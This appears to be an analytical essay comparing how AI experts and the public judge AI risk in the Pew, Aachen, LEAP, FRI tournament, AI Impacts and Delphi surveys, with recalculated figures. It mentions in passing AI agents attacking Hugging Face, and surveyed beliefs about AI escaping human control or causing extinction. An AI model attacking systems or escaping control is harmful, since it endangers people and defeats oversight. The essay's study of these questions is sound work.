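O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to long-term, speculative risks. Their data support the claim that most researchers worry most about other things, but they don't show that researchers differ from the public, because nobody asked a public sample the same open question.

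### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also examined how people combine perceived risk and benefit into an overall judgement. They averaged each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios and fitted a linear regression for each group:

value = constant + a × risk + b × benefit

| | Constant | Risk (a) | Benefit (b) | Size of a ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −10.1 | −0.195 | 0.623 | 0.31 |
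| Public | −3.6 | −0.361 | 0.703 | 0.51 |

If two experts agree about benefit but differ by 10 points in perceived risk, the one who sees more risk rates value about 2 points lower. Between two members of the public, the same difference in perceived risk corresponds to a value rating 3.6 points lower. Experts therefore give risk about a third of the weight they give benefit, and the public gives it about half.

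The weights on risk differ by 0.17, with a margin of about 0.13, so the difference is probably real but could be quite small. The weights on benefit, 0.623 and 0.703, are too close to tell apart with a sample of 119 experts.

Brauner and colleagues present this as a second way in which the groups diverge, in addition to their different ratings. It is tempting to conclude that experts are more positive about AI because they care less about risk. We can check this by putting one group's average ratings into the other group's equation. For instance, with the public's ratings and the experts' equation:

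−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) = −20.1

| Ratings of risk and benefit | Equation | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Public's | Public's | −19.8 |
| Public's | Experts' | −20.1 |
| Experts' | Public's | +0.2 |
| Experts' | Experts' | −4.3 |

Applying the experts' equation to the public's ratings of risk and benefit makes almost no difference to the public's value. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation raises it by 20 points, which is more than the whole gap between the two groups. So the different weights don't explain why experts are more positive on average. Experts give risk less weight, but their lower constant and slightly lower weight on benefit cancel the effect.

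The experts are more positive than the public mainly because they see more benefit, but also because they see less risk. The difference in perceived benefit accounts for 72% to 81% of the part of the gap that comes from the risk and benefit ratings, depending on which group's weights we use.

A regression on both groups together gives a similar result. Its term for group membership is 4.4 points, which is consistent with the published averages only if it is added to the public's predicted ratings. A member of the public who sees the same risk and benefit as an expert would therefore judge AI slightly more favourably than the expert.

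### Near-agreement on regulation

The public and experts in Pew's survey differed by 36 points in overall concern but gave almost the same answer about regulation. Most of both groups (58% of the public and 56% of experts) were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Between 16% and 21% of each group were unsure, and excluding them changes the difference between the groups on this question by only a few points.

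This is good evidence that a minister who wants to regulate AI wouldn't be siding with the public against the experts. It doesn't show that the two groups want the same rules. Someone who wants a licence for every large model and someone who wants only a label on generated images can both fear that the government will do too little. McClain and colleagues collected the answers before the 2024 presidential election, so the answers reflect expectations of a different administration.

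Another apparent agreement is weaker. Similar shares of the public (55%) and experts (57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but 26% of the public and only 4% of experts were unsure. Among those who gave a definite answer, the shares were

public: 55 ÷ 74 = 74%
experts: 57 ÷ 96 = 59%

The experts were also twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had (38% against 19%). Pew's headline that the two groups agree on control is correct for the full samples, but it depends on the public's uncertainty.

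### Explanations for the difference in concern

Researchers and commentators have attributed the difference in overall concern to trust in institutions, personal stake, knowledge and values. The surveys can test some of these explanations much better than others.

Trust is the easiest explanation to test, and it accounts for little of the gap in concern. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. For the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figures were 62% and 53%. Even if everyone who distrusted companies, and nobody else, were more concerned than excited, the 4-point difference in trust would produce only a 4-point difference in concern, far short of the 36-point gap. On the same assumption about distrust of government, the 9-point difference could produce at most 9 points.

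Among university experts, 60% lacked confidence in AI companies, almost exactly the same share as among the public. Yet about 55% of these experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US, compared with 17% of the public. Different levels of trust therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap in expectations. Trust might still matter if, for instance, distrust worries people more when they have no influence over the technology.

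Personal stake looks like a stronger explanation. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, while 15% of experts and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. The rest (9% and 33%) were unsure. An engineer whose skills are in demand and a translator who is losing clients have good reasons to see AI differently. Personal stake would also explain why experts and the public differ so much about jobs but hardly at all about bias and inaccurate information, which threaten experts as much as anyone.

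There is little support for the narrower explanation that experts are positive about AI because AI companies pay them. Experts at universities were only 8 percentage points less likely than those at companies to expect a positive impact. Working for a company did affect opinions about companies, since only 39% of company staff lacked confidence in them. But academics also have a stake in AI, because growing interest in it brings them grants, students and job offers.

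Pew could use the answers it already has to test whether personal stake helps explain the gap in concern between experts and the public. About 1,300 members of the public and 770 experts expected to benefit personally from AI. If the gap almost vanished among these people, personal stake would be a serious candidate explanation. The result still wouldn't show whether expecting to benefit came before a favorable view of AI, because someone who likes AI for other reasons may also expect to benefit from it.

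The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge explains the gap between experts and the public. Pew found that 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. But experience alone doesn't explain the gap, since among people who had used chatbots, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found them extremely or very helpful. Experts may have known how to get better answers or used chatbots for more suitable work.

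Pew's experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Knowledge seems more likely to change which harms people take seriously than to reduce worry about all of them. Its clearest effect may be on beliefs about what AI can do. Among Pew's experts, 51% thought that today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. In Aachen, too, the groups differed greatly over the personal risk from self-driving cars.

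Earlier studies that Brauner and colleagues cite also have mixed results. Two link technological competence or computer science training to greater trust in AI. Another found that people who knew more about ChatGPT, had more education and were more interested in politics saw AI as riskier.

A better test would compare people with different amounts of knowledge within the same group. The Aachen data are public and allow two versions of this test. Among the experts, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, and 57 as experts or recognised authorities. With groups this small, a difference in perceived risk would usually be detectable only if it were about 16 points or more, which is as large as the gap between experts and the public. The public sample is more promising, because Brauner and colleagues also measured its members' readiness to use AI and other technology.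 Comparing two halves of the 1,100 people would usually detect a difference of about 5 points. However, these scales measure confidence as well as knowledge, so a short factual quiz would have been better.

Values are the hardest to separate from other factors. The regression rules out one simple explanation based on values, that experts and the public see the same risks and benefits but experts are more positive because they weigh them differently. But values can also affect the ratings themselves. Two people may agree that AI will replace most customer service staff, but one will call this useful because it is cheaper, while the other will call it useless because she wants to talk to a person.

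In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, says the public fears losing core human abilities and thinks AI can't be controlled. Pew's 20-point gap between public and expert concern about human connection fits her description. Teaching people how language models work wouldn't necessarily reduce their concern about human connection, which depends on how much they value dealing with other people. The fear of losing control also includes a belief about what will happen. In Aachen, the public thought it fairly likely that AI would escape human control and the experts thought it fairly unlikely, although both groups disliked the prospect about equally.

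Researchers could separate values from beliefs by asking experts and the public to assume the same outcome. For example, they could describe a town where AI has replaced 500 office workers, 400 of whom found new jobs within a year at the same pay, and ask how good or bad this is. If experts still rated it more favourably than the public, different employment forecasts couldn't explain the gap. Researchers could also randomly vary the number who found work, which would show how much each group cares about the people who didn't.

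## What paired surveys find about the probability of harm

Experts are mostly calmer about AI than the public on attitude questions. But when LEAP asked its panelists for the probability of a serious harm event, experts gave a higher probability than the public did.

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives the medians in the first column. The other two columns come from the eighth wave, a month earlier.

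| | Harm event by 2050 | Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% | 2037 |

One panel answered all three questions, so differences between surveys can't explain why experts are both more hopeful than the public and more likely to expect a serious harm event. The superforecasters are the most hopeful group and also give the event the highest probability.

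These answers are compatible because the threshold is low for a period of more than 24 years. A single plane crash can kill 50 people. Someone can expect at least one accident of that size and still think AI will do far more good than harm.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Members of the public who think of AI mainly as a chatbot may not have considered a faulty controller in a power grid, which could explain some of the gap.

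### How firm the 27-point gap is

FRI's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give the number of respondents or the spread of their answers to the harm question, but earlier waves can be used to estimate both. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The best guide to the spread of the experts' harm forecasts is a question about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, close to the 62% for the harm event. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it more than 81% and a quarter gave it less than 30%. If the harm forecasts were as spread out, more than a quarter of the experts gave the harm event a lower probability than the median member of the public did.

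With that spread, about 1% of experts answer at each percentage point near the median. If the other two groups were similar, the second wave's sample sizes would give these approximate margins:

| Comparison | Gap in medians |
|---|---|
| Experts minus public | 27 ± 7 points |
| Superforecasters minus public | 35 ± 13 points |
| Superforecasters minus experts | 8 ± 14 points |

Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain why the public's figure is lower, but it could easily explain the difference between superforecasters and experts. The margins of error don't account for people declining to join the panel, or for many of the experts living outside the US.

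LEAP's public may also differ from other Americans. In the eighth wave, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years. Pew asked a very similar question in 2024, and only 17% of US adults expected a positive impact. Other polls suggest that Americans have become more pessimistic about AI since then, so the difference in dates probably doesn't explain the gap. Different answer options might explain it, since a third of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative". Or people who volunteer for long forecasting surveys may like technology more than most people.

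### What a repeated panel adds

LEAP's organisers began the panel in June 2025 and plan to survey it every month for at least three years. They repeat some questions in later surveys to follow the same people over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

The eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

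| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels in nine months, because the experts raised their forecasts more than the public did. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Repeating the harm question in a similar way would show whether the gap on harm is growing too.

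After a year of repeated surveys, LEAP's public panelists may have become more like the experts and less like the adults they represent, because they receive background information with the questions and can compare their forecasts with other people's when the organisers publish the results. Researchers could check by asking a new public sample the harm question at the same time as the existing one.

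### Catastrophes under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters gave separate probabilities of this disaster under slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

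| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is 12.5-fold. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

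The text of FRI's summary gives no public median for these questions, and the answer to the smaller harm question is a poor guide to it. Many people write 1% or 5% for any event they consider very unlikely, so the public's median could be higher than the experts'. In the Aachen survey, the public thought it much less unlikely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Experts may therefore expect more accidents than the public does but think AI is less likely to destroy humanity.

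The figures for slow and rapid progress also don't show how much risk faster progress would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people often use conditional forecasts, which assume that some event has happened, to address causal questions that these forecasts don't answer. If progress is most likely to be rapid when governments leave AI companies alone, an expert's estimate for the rapid world would include the danger of weak regulation as well as the danger of speed.

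LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits and added no harm probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Experts thus associate rapid progress with both more catastrophic risk and large gains in health, which helps explain how they can expect more harm than the public and still be more positive about AI.

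Both waves ended before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so neither shows how the panel reacted.

### Do experts see more risk because they expect faster progress?

LEAP's first three waves provide good evidence that experts expect more capable AI than the public does. This could explain the 27-point gap if experts also expect more capable AI to cause more accidents.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
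|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the FrontierMath problems by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours that involve help from generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

The public predicted slightly more votes for the rapid scenario than the experts did, so it didn't expect slower progress on every question. Across all the questions clearly linked to AI progress, Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. That appears to mean the expert would expect faster progress in about 58 of 100 such pairs, instead of 50, so the two groups' views overlap a great deal.

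Public forecasts closer to the experts' would not necessarily be right, but on mathematics they would have been more accurate. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

How much of the harm gap could a difference in pace explain? The median expert gave even odds that the harm event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough timetable:

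by 2035: 0.50 × 62% = 31%
by 2050: 62%

On the eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'. Suppose that the public agrees with the experts about how dangerous AI is, but expects everything to happen seven years later. Its figure for 2050 should then equal the experts' figure for 2043. A straight line between the two dates gives

31 + (62 − 31) × 8 ÷ 15 = 47.5%.

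The delay would lower the public's forecast from 62% to about 48%, closing roughly half the gap. Even that may overstate its effect. All three groups gave similar forecasts for AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 (3 to 3.5 hours), so the public expects little delay at first. Something else probably accounts for much of the difference.

The published medians can't show what that is, because very different beliefs produce the same totals. All the numbers in this table are invented except those in the last column.

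| | Chance of rapid progress | Harm if progress is rapid | Harm if it is slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ only about pace: experts | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Groups differ only about pace: public | 12.5% | 70% | 30% | 35% |
| Groups differ only about danger: experts | 50% | 80% | 44% | 62% |
| Groups differ only about danger: public | 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |

Two results from related surveys suggest that forecasts depend on what people expect AI to do, as well as on how fast they expect it to progress. In the tenth wave, the public's forecasts of deaths from disease differed less between slow and rapid progress than the experts' did. If the public thinks about harm in the same way, persuading it that progress will be fast would raise its harm forecast only modestly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that experts disagree about the economy mainly because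 they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than about how soon such AI will arrive. But that result concerns disagreement among experts, and it covers growth and jobs rather than accidents.

The superforecasters don't fit the explanation neatly either. In the first three waves they expected slightly less progress than the experts overall, yet they gave the harm event at least as high a probability. They aren't necessarily AI experts, so their answer may come from a habit of looking up how often similar events happen. Starting from the number of industrial accidents and plane crashes that kill 50 people makes it easier to imagine AI causing a similar event by 2050.

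Stronger evidence would come from asking both groups how probable the harm event is under slow progress and under rapid progress. Expectations about pace would explain the gap if it almost disappeared within each scenario, but not if experts were still 20 points higher in both.

FRI could also run a test on answers it already has, because many of the same people took part in several waves. It could fit

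harm forecast = a + b × X + c × progress forecast + error

where X is 1 for an expert and 0 for a member of the public. If b is large without the progress forecast and close to zero with it, that would support the explanation. It wouldn't prove it, since people who are impressed by AI may expect both more progress and more harm for some other reason. An experiment would be better. Researchers could show half of a new public sample the experts' forecasts of progress, chosen at random, and see whether those people then gave the harm event a higher probability than the other half.

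### Whether the public just tried less hard

Another objection is that the public's 35% reflects low effort, since members of the public spent less time on the surveys. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. But 29 minutes is still long for a survey, given that Pew aims for 10 to 15.

In their written explanations, members of the public wrote about two-thirds as much per person as experts did, which matches the difference in time. Experts wrote more than 460,000 words in those waves, and the public wrote about 1.1 million. With the second wave's sample sizes, that is roughly 550 words per expert and 360 per member of the public in each wave.

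LEAP's organisers also pay people according to accuracy, through what are known as proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, forecasters can expect the best score if they report what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 35% chance can expect these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 35% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.29 |

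The incentive is weaker for the harm question, because nobody can score a forecast of "no event by 2050" until 2050 is over.

Low effort can explain the gap only if careless people tended to enter low numbers. Numbers picked at random have a median of about 50%, and people who don't know often write "50%" as well. Removing either kind of answer would leave the public's median at 35% or lower it, which would widen the gap.

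Suppose that they all did, and that careful members of the public answered like the experts, with 30% of them at or below 35%. For the overall median to be 35%, the careless share c would have to satisfy

c + 0.30 × (1 − c) = 0.50,

which gives 29%. Nearly three in ten people would have had to enter a low number without thinking, in a group whose members had already completed other demanding studies. That is possible but not very likely.

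Murphy and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate members of the public and found that neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. But the comparison used the first three waves, which were about progress, and people can be careful about one subject and careless about another. FRI should repeat the comparison for the harm question. If the accurate half gave a median near 60% and the inaccurate half near 20%, the low-effort objection would be much stronger than it looks now.

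Murphy and colleagues raise the related concern that some people use forecasts to express preferences. This is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap, because the public is more worried than the experts, and people who used the question to express worry would have raised the public's figure.

### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the best source of incentivised forecasts on AI risk was FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports these medians for AI experts and superforecasters:

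| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' probabilities for 2100 were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. But in LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters gave the harm event a slightly higher probability than experts did. The event's smaller size probably explains most of this change. Tournament teams that doubted a catastrophe argued, for instance, that killing people in remote places would be extremely hard and that humans would defend themselves, but those arguments hardly apply to an accident with 50 deaths.

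The tournament also provided a small test of whether different expectations about progress explain disagreement about risk. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, without the assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
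| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

The ratio fell only from 8.9 to 6, so most of the disagreement remained after both groups assumed that AGI would arrive. The second question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction, and only 23 experts answered it, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, the small drop is a reason to doubt that different timelines explain most disagreements about AI risk.

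Nobody could check some of the forecasts for decades, so FRI also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, just five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters did better than others only when predicting fellow superforecasters, many of whom they may have known, so success at this task may reflect familiarity with the group more than good judgement about AI.

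Nor does the record on near-term questions decide between 3% and 0.38%, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

Comparing the tournament with LEAP shows how much the choice of experts can affect the results. Both defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of progress. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance even if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The tournament's 30 AI experts were a much smaller and differently chosen group, so the lower estimates don't show that experts have become less worried. LEAP's repeated questions are a better way to detect such a change.

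### AI Impacts' surveys and the missing public poll

AI Impacts has asked far more experts about extinction than FRI has, but its respondents had less time for each answer and no reward for accuracy. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), split respondents among several versions of its question about human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

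| Stated cause | Median |
|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

Respondents gave the last version the highest probability. It should have the lowest, or at most the same as the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could lead to disaster. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Since many people answer in round numbers, a fairly small change in opinion could also have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

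This 5-point difference between wordings is larger than the gap of at most 4 points between the tournament's AI experts and its public sample. An analyst who compared the 10% with a public answer to the first wording could easily mistake the effect of wording for that of expertise.

The nearest public surveys match AI Impacts' work in wording or in date, but not in both:

- Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey asked the public about outcomes similar to those in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, but two years later and with a different way of answering.
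- YouGov's poll of November 2023 was close in date to the 2023 survey. It found that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, which is a level of concern and can't be subtracted from a probability.
- FRI's public sample gave probabilities, but in 2022 and for extinction alone, whereas AI Impacts also counts a permanent loss of human power.

The edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026 has the same problem. YouGov polled Americans at about the time the AI Impacts respondents answered, in December 2024, but again asked only how concerned they were.

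A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by copying one of AI Impacts' questions word for word and running a public poll during the next expert survey. The poll should give each respondent one version of the question at random, as AI Impacts did, to check whether mentioning control raises the public's estimate too.

### A Delphi study without a public sample

The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts covers a wider range of harms than LEAP, but only experts took part. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Over three rounds, these experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, was to cause harm at five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030.

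MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

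Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the figure for dangerous capabilities as 21.5%. That is higher than LEAP's forecasts would suggest. The median LEAP expert gave a one-in-four chance that the harm event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies

0.25 × 62% = 15.5%

for an event that needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single risk with a much higher threshold for deaths and slightly less time.

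Several differences could explain this. The Delphi definition includes intangible harms, which may be easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. The study reports means, which a few high answers can raise well above the median. It also assumes no new safety measures, while LEAP's experts could expect governments and companies to react. Many of the study's experts had volunteered or joined through professional networks, and such people may be more worried than others.

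The 24 probabilities can't be added to give the chance of any catastrophe. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ = 85%.

If the categories overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under many of them, the total probability of harm could be little more than the largest single figure. For example, a cyberattack that uses dangerous capabilities and spreads false information would belong to three of the categories.

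The 21.5% covers one type of risk until 2030, while the LEAP public's 35% covers any AI-driven event above a much lower threshold until 2050, so the difference between them doesn't show that experts are less alarmed.

The lack of a public sample is a loss because the experts judged AI users and the general public to be most vulnerable to these risks. A matching public survey could cover two or three of the 24 risks, using the same definitions and the same assumption about safety measures. Researchers should then compare the public's answers with the experts' first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing their colleagues' views.
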